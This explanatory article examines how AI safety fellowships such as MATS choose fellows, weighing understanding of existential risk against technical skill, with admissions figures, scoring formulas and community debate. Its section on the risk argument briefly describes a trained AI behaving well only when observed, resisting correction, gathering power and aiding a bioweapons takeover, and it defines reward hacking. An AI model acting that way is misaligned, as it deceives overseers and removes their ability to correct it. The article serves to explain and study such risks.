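# What AI safety fellowships should select for: understanding of existential risk or technical output

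## What are AI safety fellowships, and what is in dispute?

AI safety is the field of research on how to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, including the loss of human control over very capable systems. An AI safety fellowship is a temporary, usually paid placement, most often about three months long, in which a newcomer does a research project under an experienced researcher. *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) calls such programmes the most common route from outside the field into a research role.

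People who work in AI safety disagree about who the programmes should admit and what they should teach. Some want fellows who understand why advanced AI might pose an existential risk (a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future). Others care more about whether fellows can write code, run experiments and publish than about how well they can explain why AI might pose that risk.

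### What a fellow gets

MATS, a research non-profit with offices in Berkeley and London, runs the best-known fellowship, and its terms are fairly typical of selective programmes. Fellows work full time for 10 to 12 weeks. According to MATS's *Autumn 2026* (2026), each fellow meets for at least an hour a week with a mentor, who may work at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI or a smaller research group. A MATS research manager follows the project, helps when it gets stuck and assists with grant applications. The fellow submits a research plan about halfway through and presents the results at a symposium at the end. For the autumn 2026 cohort, MATS (2026) offered each fellow $5,000 a month in pay and $8,000 a month for computing time, and covered housing, meals and travel.

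Many fellows stay much longer than three months. They can apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, and roughly 80% of applicants get it. The funding is $7,680 a month in the terms MATS published for the same cohort. Many mentors work at organisations that hire safety researchers, so the whole period can serve as a long job trial.

A fellow's freedom depends on the stream, which is the group of fellows working under one mentor or mentoring team. In a MATS stream on cybersecurity benchmarks, the mentors assign the direction and leave the tactics to the fellow. Anthropic's mentors pitch projects at the start, and fellows spend about a week trying some out before stating their preferences. One biosecurity mentor lets the fellow scope the project, offers two half-hour meetings a week and tells applicants not to expect help with debugging.

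Other full-time programmes vary the length and the money more than the format. Larkin listed these terms in November 2026:

| Programme | Place | Length | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | Berkeley and London | 12 weeks | $1,250 a week, housing, meals |
| LASR Labs | London | 13 weeks | £15,000, food, office space, travel support |
| ERA | Cambridge, UK | 10 weeks | Stipend, meals, transport, visa costs |
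| Astra | Berkeley | 5 months | $8,400 a month |
| ARENA (a bootcamp) | London | 4–5 weeks | Travel, accommodation, meals |

ARENA, in the last row, trains engineers who want to move into safety work. Participants already know Python and some linear algebra, calculus and probability. They work through a set curriculum and are not expected to produce new findings. Introductory courses require even less preparation. BlueDot Impact runs the best-known ones, which are online and have reached more than 7,000 people, according to *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours. Broadly, these courses teach the arguments about AI risk, bootcamps like ARENA teach technical tools, and fellowships expect research. An applicant can reach a fellowship well trained in either the arguments or the tools but with no training in the other, and MATS states that it requires no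 prior experience in AI safety.

An AI safety fellowship most closely resembles a PhD. In both, a junior researcher does original work under a senior one, and MATS itself compares applying to its streams with applying to PhD supervisors. But a doctorate ends in a degree and takes several years, so a student has time to discover that a research question is bad and choose another, while a ten-week fellowship leaves time for perhaps one such mistake.

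The format also exists outside machine learning. Fellows at GovAI, an AI governance research centre, carry out a policy research project under expert guidance, according to its *UK Winter Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026). The Tarbell Fellowship trains journalists. The word "fellowship" is also used loosely. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship 2027* gives people already doing a doctorate a yearly budget of $7,000 for conferences and computing, plus some smaller grants, but no living stipend.

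### How the sector grew

80,000 Hours estimates that a few dozen people worked full time on reducing the risks of advanced AI in 2017. AI Safety Camp, now a part-time programme of project teams, began in 2018. MATS followed in 2021–22 as a part-time project run by Stanford students. Ryan Kidd, a physicist from the University of Queensland, took part in the pilot and sent one of the organisers a document on how he would improve the programme. He and Christian Smith have led it since late 2022. Kidd's story comes from *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (Bergal, 2026). Bergal helps decide grants at Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder and a backer of MATS.

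Fellowships were then a minor route into the field. In 2023, Bergal's team asked 329 people in or near the field what had most shaped their careers. Of these, 82 named a university group among their top four influences and 6 named MATS. The team found its respondents partly through the organisations it funds, and the answers mostly reflect 2020 to 2022, so the figures describe that period only roughly and shouldn't be applied to the present. Bergal also has the impression that before 2023 far more people came to AI safety through effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good, whereas newcomers now tend to meet AI safety directly. If she is right, many early fellows had spent years around the arguments about extinction before they applied, and a programme could assume that background in 2022 but cannot now.

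The field has grown steeply since then. 80,000 Hours estimates that it had over a thousand full-time workers in 2025. In April 2026 Kairos, a non-profit that runs several training programmes, counted more than 20 research fellowships launched in recent years and expected 2,000 to 2,500 fellows in 2026 alone. The programmes would then train about twice as many people in one year as the whole field employed the year before. The comparison is crude, because many fellows take part alongside a job or a degree, but it explains why the choice of fellows matters to people outside the programmes. Kairos's own remote programme, SPAR, accounts for a good share of the fellows, with more than 300 mentees reported. Kairos calls SPAR the largest AI safety research fellowship, while Larkin's map lists MATS as the largest. Nearly all of this training is for research. Kairos and Constellation, the Berkeley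 research centre behind Astra, estimate that only around 300 people will train in 2026 for other kinds of safety work, such as running organisations or communicating with the public.

Philanthropy pays for much of the expansion. Bergal's team gave over $150 million in 2025 to grantees including MATS, BlueDot and Constellation, though that sum also covers conferences, student groups and much else. Kairos had raised $50 million by early September 2026. MATS now runs three cohorts a year and has added tracks for biosecurity and for people who want to found organisations.

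Several of the newest programmes are for more senior people. Larkin's November list includes a MATS Residency of 6 to 24 months, which pays $155,000 to $285,000 a year to researchers with their own agenda, and an Anthropic Residency for established technical leaders. NDTV's *Anthropic Opens 2 Fellowships Across Science, Engineering, Policy And Law* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Anthropic also advertised two four-month fellowships paying $100,000 to $167,000, one for scientists and engineers and one for philosophers, economists, lawyers and others. Fellows find where Claude, the company's AI model, falls short of expert reasoning and help it improve. Business Today's *Anthropic opens applications for 2027 STEM & conceptual reasoning fellowships* (2026) reports that datasets and tests from an earlier pilot cohort already feed into Claude's training. This work comes close to capabilities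 research, the field's term for work whose main effect is to make AI systems more powerful, though an applicant could easily mistake the programmes for safety fellowships.

### The argument a fellow might have to explain

The case for existential risk starts from some companies' stated intention to build superintelligence, which *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* (Singh, 2026) defines as AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities across a broad range of tasks. Developers do not write the aims of such systems by hand. They run a training procedure that adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until its outputs score well, then have to infer from its behaviour what it has learned to aim at. A model might behave well in training because it acquired the intended aim, because it acquired a different aim that produces the same behaviour in training,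 or because it learned to behave well only when observed.

A system can achieve almost any aim more easily if it keeps running, keeps that aim unchanged and controls more money, computers and influence. A capable system with a slightly wrong aim would therefore have reason to resist correction and gather power, even without any malice towards people. If it were far more capable than its overseers, it might succeed, and they would not get a second chance. Testing can reveal failures, as Singh notes, but it cannot prove that none remain. Nobody can safely test the most important case, in which a system really could take control. Researchers turn this worry into threat models, which are specific accounts of how an AI system could cause harm. For example, mentors in one MATS biosecurity stream are open to work on how AI systems, alone or with human partners, might use bioweapons in a takeover.

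Some researchers reject the argument, for different reasons. Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks the drive to dominate is a product of human evolution and does not come with intelligence. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread through the economy slowly enough for people and institutions to keep control of it. By contrast, Singh quotes Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, telling WIRED that by general consensus the next year or two is "crunch time for humanity". LeCun, Narayanan and Kapoor would dispute that consensus.

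### Understanding, belief, motivation, taste and skill

A person can hold any of these views and still explain the argument well. Conceptual understanding is the ability to explain and assess the case for and against existential risk from AI. It is different from believing the conclusion and from mission alignment, which is the wish to reduce the risk. Research taste is judgement about which questions are worth pursuing and how to narrow them to a workable size. Engineering skill is the ability to build experiments that run and measure what they should. Publications record past work and depend partly on skill, but also on collaborators, time and luck.

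Ines, an invented applicant, has been a software engineer for six years, most recently in fraud detection at a bank, and does very well on timed programming tests. She is the fourth of seven authors on a conference paper, for which she built the data pipeline, but the idea came from someone else. When an interviewer asks why AI might cause human extinction, she explains the argument clearly, then says that the step from an AI having the wrong aim to seeking power is weak. She puts the chance of catastrophe this century at one in a hundred, which she thinks is far too high, and wants to spend her career lowering it. Her research proposal is to test forty models for deception in ten weeks. It contains no theory of change, meaning that she has not worked out what anyone would do differently after seeing the results.

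A programme that ranked applicants by test scores and papers would admit Ines. So would one that asked applicants to explain the risk clearly, but for an ability the first programme didn't assess. A programme that judged understanding by how worried applicants said they were might reject her in favour of someone who is terrified of AI but can't describe any way it would cause harm. Her poor taste in research projects would matter a great deal to a mentor who expects fellows to find their own, but hardly at all to one who assigns them.

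Suppose Ines wanted the fellowship mainly because it leads to a well-paid job at an AI company. Her code, her paper and her explanation of the risk would look the same in her application. Her motive might not show until two years later, when she has to choose between a safety team and a team that makes the models more powerful.

The dispute became explicit in November 2025, when Kidd argued on LessWrong, a forum where much of the field debates in public, that AI safety undervalues founders and organisers. Kidd added in the comments that the bar at MATS had risen with every cohort. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, replied that the median participant had got worse, and that by the end of the programme half of participants could not really explain why AI might be an existential risk, however skilled they were at machine learning.

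## How do programmes choose their fellows today?

In the same exchange, Kidd gave acceptance rates for MATS. It accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022, its first cohort with open applications, and 4.3% in summer 2025, or about 7% of those who finished every stage of the application. A low rate means that many people apply for each place. It doesn't prove that fellows have got better, and Kidd did not claim that it did. It also doesn't show what successful applicants have in common, which depends on what MATS asks of applicants and who judges them, and both have changed a lot since 2022.

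### How MATS chose fellows before 2026

The MATS pilot had five participants, all from the first run of the introductory course that became BlueDot Impact. Kidd, one of the five, described this to Jacob Haimes, host of the podcast *Into AI Safety*. They had therefore all encountered the arguments about AI risk before starting a project.

When the programme opened applications in spring 2022, its name stood for "ML Alignment Theory Scholars". Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend. *SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program 2022* (Kidd, Warlop and ozhang, 2022) listed an understanding of the alignment research landscape first among the traits of an ideal applicant. Applicants also answered questions from individual mentors, several of whom, such as John Wentworth and Stuart Armstrong, worked mainly on theory.

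Kidd agrees that mentors at MATS (now short for Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security) have shifted from theoretical towards empirical work, meaning experiments on real models. This affects admissions because mentors choose the fellows. In 2022 Kidd picked the mentors himself, mostly people whose writing had influenced him or who worked out of the same Berkeley office. He told Haimes that this later seemed to him an arbitrary way to steer a field.

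MATS now consults a committee of experts to choose mentors, and competition among mentors has become stiff too. *MATS Mentor Selection* reports that 87 people applied to be mentors for winter 2024–25 and asked for 223 fellows in total, when MATS had about 80 places. For summer 2026, 275 applied and MATS turned away about four in five. Thirty advisers reviewed the applications. MATS accepted roughly the top tenth outright and rejected the bottom 40%. For the rest, it looked at how fellows and staff had rated returning mentors, and tried to cover a wide range of research agendas. Kidd calls this a chain of trust, in which experts choose mentors and mentors choose fellows. He also says that MATS wants the strongest applicants rather than the ones it could improve most, because strong people will be ready to lead research and supervise others sooner.

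Until summer 2025, each MATS stream reviewed its own applicants. *My experience applying to MATS 6.0* describes the summer 2024 round. One part of the form listed 18 mentors, ten of whom had set questions, some requiring answers of several hundred words. The applicant answered questions from 13 mentors in total and got three interviews, then accepted an offer from a mentor whose questions they had not had time to answer. A few mentors also asked for a timed coding exercise or a score from CodeSignal, a commercial timed programming test.

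Under this system, a mentor who cared about the arguments for existential risk could ask every applicant about them. But central screening grew. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* set out a plan to pre-screen more applicants for software engineering. MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* reports that the programme then added some central review for winter 2026 and fully centralised the process for summer 2026.

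### Who published the figures for summer 2026

Outsiders can follow the summer 2026 cohort, 10.0, more closely than any other, thanks to a set of 31 statistical analyses dated 10 May 2026. The analyses have no named author and sit outside the main MATS website, but MATS (2026) almost certainly produced them. They draw on application records and mentors' ratings from several cohorts and end with recommendations for the next intake. MATS's *10.0 process & design questions* also credits a colleague, by first name, with spotting a fault in the application form, and the MATS staff page lists a person of that name who runs the application process.

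A language model probably wrote part of the text. The commentary in MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* describes a modest decline in the share of applicants with doctorates, but the table beside it shows the share rising from 20% to 28% over four cohorts and then dropping to 8%. The number of people who reached the final stage is 804 in one analysis and 1,064 in two others. The procedure and the scoring formula are described the same way throughout, so those descriptions are fairly reliable. Individual counts are less reliable, and the commentary is the least reliable.

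### From 2,200 applications to 126 offers

Applicants began by describing their background, experience and motivation. They picked one or more of five tracks: empirical research, theory, policy and strategy, technical governance, and compute infrastructure. A language model screened out people who clearly fell short of a minimum standard, and about nine in ten passed. The model also produced advice on which streams might suit each applicant.

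At the second stage, a language model scored the remaining applicants' materials against set rubrics. On the empirical track, MATS combined these scores into a single composite score and sent the applicants with the highest composites on to the streams. Most rejections happened at this stage, which eliminated about 60% of those who had passed the screen.

Mentors made their choices only at the third stage. Applicants named the streams they wanted, and each stream reviewed its own applicants, tested or interviewed some of them, and drew up a ranked list. MATS made offers to those high on the lists and put the others on a waiting list. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* has these totals:

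| Stage | People | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached the streams | 804 | 36.5% |
| Got a test, an interview or a ranking | 519 | 23.6% |
| Made at least one stream's ranked list | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

According to MATS's summaries, about 600 people reached the streams. That figure fits the empirical track, which accounted for 638 of the 804. Empirical research was by far the most popular track, with 1,683 applicants against 687 for theory, though many people chose more than one.

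MATS probably became harder to enter after summer 2025. The offer rate of 5.7% is lower than Kidd's figure of about 7% for that summer. His headline figure of 4.3% is less comparable because it seems to include people who began an application and gave up. Completed applications rose by about half in the year, from 1,454 to 2,210.

About a quarter of the applicants had applied before. Streams ranked 15.2% of them, compared with 6.2% of first-time applicants, mostly because more of the returning applicants passed the earlier stages. They may have become better researchers or learned how to write a MATS application, or keener people may be more likely to reapply. The data can't separate these explanations.

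### What the composite rewards

MATS's *Are the composite weights right?* gives the formula for the empirical track:

composite = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

technical execution = 0.50 × machine-learning engineering + 0.30 × software engineering + 0.20 × mathematics

MATS multiplied each applicant's research-skills score by a relevance factor before adding up the scores. The factor was 1.0 if the applicant's experience was directly relevant to their chosen streams, 0.85 if it was adjacent and 0.60 if it was distant. MATS chose the main weights by judgement, but weights fitted afterwards to the mentors' rankings would have predicted those rankings only slightly better.

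Suppose an applicant scores 8 for research, 9 for machine-learning engineering, 9 for software engineering, 7 for mathematics and 6 for soft skills on an illustrative ten-point scale. Their technical execution score is then 4.5 + 2.7 + 1.4 = 8.6. If they have directly relevant experience, their composite score is 7.91, of which research contributes 4.00, technical execution 3.01 and soft skills 0.90.

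The composite drops to 6.31 if the same person's experience is distant from the chosen streams, because the 8 for research then counts as 4.8. It drops only to 7.49 if the experience is directly relevant but the software engineering score is 5 instead of 9. Even perfect tens in engineering, mathematics and soft skills wouldn't make up the loss from distant experience, since they would raise the composite only to 7.40.

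The composite favours people who have already done research close to what the mentors do, so it is not simply a coding score. At full relevance, one point of research skill is worth nearly five points of software engineering. An applicant who has run a good experiment on a language model can receive a relevance factor of 1.0 without being able to explain why such a model might endanger anyone, although someone who has worked on AI safety has presumably heard the arguments.

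The formula has no term for understanding of existential risk. Ines, the invented bank engineer, would have gained nothing in the composite from her clear account of the argument. She would also have lost 40% of her research score if her fraud-detection work counted as distant. MATS asked about risk separately. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* explains that applicants ranked a set of AI risks and received a score from 0 to 100 for how closely their order matched a reference order. This tests agreement more than explanation. Applicants also listed the safety courses, programmes and organisations they had been involved with, and wrote how long they had engaged with the subject.

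The order of the stages matters as much as the weights. On the empirical track, the composite came before the mentors' review, so a mentor who prized understanding had to choose mainly from applicants who had already scored well on research and engineering. MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* describes three ways around the composite: a CodeSignal score in the top tenth, a recommendation for a particular stream, and a separate process that the mentor Neel Nanda runs for his own trainees. MATS had no equivalent route for applicants who explained the risks unusually well.

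Policy and governance applicants faced a different rubric. It replaced the empirical formula's technical execution with analytical communication and used two relevance factors instead of one. Some of these applicants also wrote a sample piece as a work test, according to MATS's *Does the policy/governance rubric work?*. Applicants who argued well in writing had a better chance of getting credit for it under this rubric, although the argument did not have to be about extinction.

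### What the mentors look for

Once applicants reached the streams, the tests varied. About 394 people on the empirical track took a research-taste test, in which they assessed a hypothetical research direction involving nanobots. Streams could choose whether to use it, and MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* notes that one possible grade was "Cheated", for people who had misused AI tools. Anthropic and OpenAI jointly ran a stream called Megastream, which had its own five-hour take-home test in research engineering.

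MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* reports that streams also favoured different applicants. Interpretability streams, which study what goes on inside a model, tended to rank applicants with strong research and mathematics scores. Oversight and control streams, which look for ways to supervise AI systems and limit the damage they could do, leaned towards applicants strong in software engineering and soft skills.

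Some requirements are even more specific. For autumn 2026, the Alignment Research Center, a small theory group, asked MATS applicants for a strong mathematical background. A biosecurity stream did not insist on a science degree but asked for people who would contact companies, build prototypes and keep trying new angles. One MATS mentor has picked fellows who would be happy to sit and think for the whole programme without feeling pressured to produce anything. Leaving the choice to mentors therefore doesn't commit MATS to selecting for technical output, but the kind of fellows it gets will depend on the mix of mentors it accepts.

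Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, asks more of applicants than most mentors do. In late 2025, MATS told applicants to expect to spend about 12 hours on research for his work test. Applicants have to choose what to investigate and decide when to drop a bad idea, so the test can reveal research taste as well as coding ability. Kidd thinks the test is extremely good at identifying strong people. It is also a lot of unpaid work for someone with a job or children.

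### What changed after cohort 10.0

The May analysis ended with ten recommendations for the autumn 2026 cohort, 11.0. MATS proposed, for example, to drop CodeSignal or give it less weight, reject anyone whose composite score fell below a fixed minimum, tell mentors which applicants had references from AI safety organisations, and set a clearer rule on applicants' use of AI. It also proposed keeping the risk-ranking score as a low-effort screen, with a warning not to trust it blindly.

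MATS may not have had time to act on much of this, because applications for the autumn cohort closed on 7 June, four weeks after the date on the analysis. It still made some changes. The autumn cohort had seven tracks instead of five, and applicants chose tracks first and streams only after passing the first stage. At the second stage, MATS used standardised assessments on certain tracks to measure the skills it considered most predictive of success. Applicants could not use language models to write any part of the application unless a test explicitly allowed it, and MATS warned that it checked. Coding assessments were still a possible requirement.

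In the next round, for winter 2027, MATS asked applicants for two long written answers and gave them a 20-minute test of numerical, probabilistic and spatial reasoning. Applicants to the empirical track who passed that stage faced one or two further assessments, covering research taste and technical implementation, before they could apply to any stream. The coding assessment takes three to five hours. Research taste had previously been an optional test at the last stage, but applicants could now be tested on it earlier. In the final step, mentors rank applicants, applicants rank streams, and each successful applicant gets a single offer, according to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*.

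MATS's descriptions of a good applicant differ slightly. Its advice page from late 2025 tells people to be familiar with models of AI risk and lists mission alignment first among the qualities mentors want. The two main requirements on the autumn 2026 application page are strong motivation to contribute to AI safety and evidence of technical aptitude or research potential. *MATS Winter 2027 applications are now open* welcomes technical researchers with no background in machine learning, provided they reason well and show research potential. An applicant could meet both main requirements on the autumn 2026 page without being able to explain the argument for existential risk.

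### Other programmes

Anthropic's Fellows Program, a safety fellowship separate from the company's stream at MATS, takes people with long research records and people with almost none. In 2025, the program and MATS together were probably the company's main source of recruits for safety roles, so Anthropic has good reason to look for fellows who could do those jobs afterwards.

SPAR, a remote programme run by Kairos, is easier to get into than MATS. It is part-time and pays no stipend, and in late 2025 it accepted roughly three times as many people in one round as MATS did. MATS recommends SPAR as a way to get research experience before applying, so SPAR's admissions decisions help determine who later becomes a MATS fellow.

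The Sydney AI Safety Fellowship sets the most explicit requirement for conceptual understanding. For its early 2026 round, the organisers expected applicants to know four sets of ideas already:

- **Instrumental convergence:** the step from having almost any aim to seeking power, which Ines found weak.
- **The orthogonality thesis:** a system can combine high intelligence with almost any aim.
- **Outer and inner alignment:** developers have to choose a training objective that captures what they want, and the system has to end up pursuing that objective.
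- **Reward hacking:** a system scores well in training without doing the intended task.

Applicants also needed to know the basics of machine learning, even if they planned to work on governance. The organisers were willing to make exceptions for people who would catch up before the start, and they expected less knowledge of safety theory from people who knew a particular threat well, such as biological or cyber attacks. They advised people who wanted to spend all their time coding to look for another programme. In a typical week, fellows did five to ten hours of project work and spent two hours in discussion.

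The organisers don't mention testing applicants on these concepts, and a quick learner could pick up the vocabulary in a few days without being able to say where the argument is weak. But the fellowship offers no stipend or accommodation, and the organisers discourage people who want prestige or whose main aim is to advance their careers. Someone who only wanted a well-paid job at an AI company would have less reason to apply there than to MATS.

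## Why select for understanding of existential risk?

Kidd accepts that more and more MATS mentors care mainly about how well fellows carry out research and less about what they know of AI safety strategy, and he thinks this is good for the field. Habryka and several others think it is a mistake. Lermen, who was a MATS fellow in summer 2023 and summer 2025, goes further than most of them. In *Simon Lermen's Shortform*, he says his intuition is that someone with a high level of understanding and no technical skill is worth more to AI safety than someone with good skills and no understanding. Another commenter replied that a person with no technical skill at all would be an armchair theorist, with nothing to keep their opinions in touch with reality.

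Most programmes have to decide how much technical skill to give up for a better understanding of existential risk, rather than choose one or the other. The answer depends on what that understanding is supposed to achieve.

### Steering what graduates do

Habryka's main argument concerns the years after the fellowship. It has three premises:

1. Most of a programme's effect comes from its graduates' later careers, because the project itself lasts only about three months.
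2. The programme has no authority over graduates once they leave.
3. People with no strong reason to do otherwise tend to follow pay and prestige, which currently lead towards building more powerful AI.

He concludes that a programme should admit people who already want to reduce the risk, and strengthen that motivation while they attend. He calls selecting and cultivating motivation "by far the best steering tool we have".

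The best objection is that people do useful work for many reasons. Someone indifferent to extinction can still build good software for alignment researchers out of curiosity or pride in the work. Habryka replied that those motives are easier to satisfy by helping to build more powerful AI systems. His reply is convincing about careers but less so about individual jobs. An engineer on a six-month contract to build a tool will build it whatever they think about extinction. But fellows will choose their own jobs after the fellowship, so his reply applies to them.

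This argument supports selecting for mission alignment, and it supports selecting for understanding only if understanding changes what people do. One commenter claimed, without offering data, that people who genuinely understood why AI might go badly would be much less likely to work on capabilities at OpenAI. But the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic knew the arguments about AI risk well and went on to build frontier AI companies.

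Another commenter helped the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety organisations, with recruiting workshops between 2018 and 2020. The commenter's most obvious effect was on a participant who arrived with little interest in AI safety and left saying they would work on it. A few months later, the participant quit a job outside machine learning to do capabilities research at OpenAI. One case proves little, but it suggests that a programme should be wary of enthusiasm for AI safety that began during the programme itself.

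The commenter who had defended indifferent engineers later agreed that mentors may be short-sighted and pick whoever will get the current project done. MATS could correct for that, the commenter said, by favouring people who would reduce the risk over a whole career, and it would lose little skill by doing so because it received a hundred times as many applicants as it could take. In summer 2026, however, MATS had between 17 and 18 applicants per offer, and only 189 people made any stream's ranked list for 126 offers. If MATS had insisted on fellows whom some mentor had ranked, it could have turned down only one in three of them for weak motivation. It probably had more room than that, since a mentor with two places has little reason to rank twenty people.

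### Choosing what to work on

leogao argues in *leogao's Shortform* that most well-executed research is still useless because it went in the wrong direction. A fellow who can't judge whether a research agenda matters will probably adopt the mentor's. If the mentor has chosen badly, the fellow's skill is wasted, and if many mentors have made the same bad choice, a fellowship repeats the error across many fellows. Programmes should therefore admit people who can tell when an agenda isn't worth pursuing.

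The example in the MATS debate is cohort 5.0, from winter 2023–24. A critic who had raised the problem at the time estimated that a third to a half of the cohort's projects were in mechanistic interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. The critic thought the field would now be meaningfully worse off if MATS had kept sending strong engineers into that area who lacked the skills to evaluate how useful it was. MATS later moved away from it, though the critic didn't know why.

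If MATS changed course by choosing different mentors, the example is a better argument for choosing mentors well than for selecting fellows who understand existential risk. A new set of mentors can redirect a hundred projects at once. Habryka answers that being good at research doesn't make someone good at strategy, and that most of the mentors whose work he admires don't necessarily know what matters most for the field. The experts who choose the mentors could share the same blind spots. A newcomer would then have to be right where experienced people are wrong, which will happen occasionally but is a lot to expect of someone in their first three months.

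Defenders of the current approach also say that senior researchers already have more good ideas than they can carry out. The critic of cohort 5.0 replied that this was just as true three years earlier, and that it doesn't show the field has spread its effort well. Another commenter doubted that there are so many good ideas, because the field seems to have hardly any that are likely to solve alignment.

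Understanding existential risk is only part of the judgement this argument calls for. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* describes research taste as including decisions about which hypotheses to consider, how to weigh the danger of advancing capabilities, and when to drop a line of work. Ines, the invented bank engineer, can explain the case for existential risk, yet her research proposal has no theory of change. She needs to understand the threat to ask whether a project addresses it, but understanding it hasn't led her to ask that question.

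A fellow on an assigned project may also have no chance to use good judgement until the extension or their first job. MATS has tried to give fellows some independence from their mentors. In winter 2022–23 it introduced support staff who discuss research strategy with fellows one to one. The staff keep these discussions separate from evaluation so that fellows can raise problems they wouldn't take to their mentors.

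Kidd pointed out that the technical mentors Habryka rates highly seem to care most about research ability and to think that people can learn strategy and taste on the job. Habryka agreed that people often can, but he still worried about recruiting those who don't seem to care deeply about existential risk.

### Applicants who want the credential

Fellowships have become worth attending for reasons unrelated to their purpose. Habryka calls the result adversarial selection, and the argument runs as follows:

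1. As a programme becomes more prestigious and its graduates get better jobs, more people apply for the name or the job.
2. These applicants work on whatever the programme measures.
3. The easiest things to measure, such as code and papers, are also what a person needs for a career in capabilities research.

A programme that selects on technical output will therefore admit more people who don't care about its aims, even as its scores improve.

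Some invented numbers show how large the effect could be. Suppose a programme selects only on skill, and applicants who care about the risk are as skilled as those who want the credential. At first it has 40 places and 120 applicants, of whom 100 care about the risk and 20 want the credential, so about 33 of the 40 fellows care about the risk. A few years later it has 100 places and 2,000 applicants, of whom 300 care about the risk and 1,700 want the credential. Now only about 15 of the 100 fellows care about the risk, although three times as many such people applied. The acceptance rate has dropped from 33% to 5%, so the programme looks far more selective from outside.

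Nobody has published the proportion of fellows who are concerned about existential risk. Kidd cited rising mentor ratings, job placements and CodeSignal scores as evidence that fellows are getting technically stronger. Habryka replied that adversarial selection would also lead to a falling acceptance rate, and that ratings may have risen because more mentors now want machine-learning skill and get it. Kidd said this explanation of the ratings was basically correct. Habryka also wanted to see the ratings broken down by mentor. None of these figures shows whether fellows have become less concerned about the risk.

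A drop in understanding could also have a more innocent explanation. One commenter suggested that the first cohorts drew on people who had been interested in AI safety for years and had been waiting for something like MATS. Once those people had attended, later and larger cohorts had to include newcomers, who may be sincere but not have read much yet. A programme that required understanding at entry would turn them away along with the careerists, so it matters which explanation is right.

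In *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025), Kidd responds to the worry about growth by arguing that programmes such as ARENA and MATS can enforce high standards if outreach brings in many weak people. Those standards would screen out weak applicants, but not very able ones whose goal isn't to reduce existential risk. Asking applicants to explain the risk might not screen out this second group either, since able people can learn the expected answers.

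Lermen would rather discourage people who mainly want a line on their CV from applying. He suggests that the MATS website should say AI could kill everyone, which might put them off. A commenter objected that talk like this gets nervous laughter from a general audience, and thought that people who are very worried, meet the technical bar and aren't already committed elsewhere would be exceedingly rare. Another drawback is that the proposal filters on belief. Ines, who puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a hundred, might read such a page and decide that MATS wanted someone more frightened.

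### The best few fellows

If a handful of people account for most of what a programme achieves, the best fellows matter much more than the average one. A commenter on Lermen's post applied this to MATS, suggesting that early fellows may have been slightly worse on average than today's but more varied, and so included more outstanding people. Early fellows were selected more for engagement with a field that few people had heard of. The commenter described the argument as about 80% armchair reasoning and 20% observation.

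The arithmetic can work even when the gap between the averages is large. The table compares two invented groups on a made-up scale of research ability, assuming that ability follows a normal distribution (a bell curve). The standard deviation measures how widely ability varies around the average.

| | Earlier group | Later group |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0 | 0.5 |
| Standard deviation | 1.5 | 1 |
| Share above 0 | 50% | 69% |
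| Share above 1.5 | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| Share above 3 | 2.3% | 0.6% |
| Share below −3 | 2.3% | 0.02% |

A score of 3 is (3 − 0) / 1.5 = 2 standard deviations above the mean in the earlier group, and (3 − 0.5) / 1 = 2.5 in the later one. That small difference makes people above 3 almost four times as common in the earlier group. The two groups have equal shares of people above 1.5, and anyone whose bar for fellows is lower than that should prefer the later group. The earlier group also has about a hundred times as many people below −3, so it would produce more extremely bad fellows as well as more extremely good ones.

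The result depends on the assumptions. If the earlier group's standard deviation were 1.2 instead of 1.5, its share above 3 would drop to 0.6% and its advantage would disappear. The advantage would also disappear if the later group's mean were 1 instead of 0.5, because that group's share above 3 would rise to 2.3%. Even under the original assumptions, a later cohort of 110 would contain as many people above 3, on average, as an earlier cohort of 30, and MATS made 126 offers for summer 2026. Similarly, Kidd thinks that Connectors, MATS's term for people with a strong bent for creating new research agendas, have fallen as a share of each cohort while their number has generally grown.

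The argument applies to MATS only if early fellows varied much more in ability than later ones and the field's progress depends on people far better than the ordinary good researcher. leogao believes the second condition holds and calls research impact "super super long tailed". As for the first, Lermen remembers a few people in the summer 2023 cohort who impressed him a great deal and fewer in summer 2025, but he also remembers more very incompetent people in 2023. This is the pattern we would expect if the argument were right, but it is one person's memory of two cohorts, and Lermen may have been harder to impress in 2025, after two more years of experience.

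This reasoning also assumes that the extra variety came from selecting people for their interest in the arguments. MATS accepted a third of its applicants in summer 2022, and a programme that accepts a larger share of applicants usually ends up with a more mixed group, whatever it selects for. If the higher acceptance rate was the cause, adding a test of understanding to a process that makes offers to fewer than 6% of applicants wouldn't bring the variety back. MATS might do better to keep a few places for applicants its mentors strongly disagree about.

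### The pull of tractable problems

John Wentworth, a theorist and one of the first MATS mentors, thinks the problem extends well beyond admissions. *The Field of AI Alignment* (Wentworth, 2024) compares most AI safety researchers to a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because he can see there, although he dropped them in the park. Progress on easy problems is visible, but progress on the problems that might decide whether humanity survives is rare and hard to measure. Because researchers and funders respond to visible progress, the field fills up with people working on easy problems, whether or not those problems matter.

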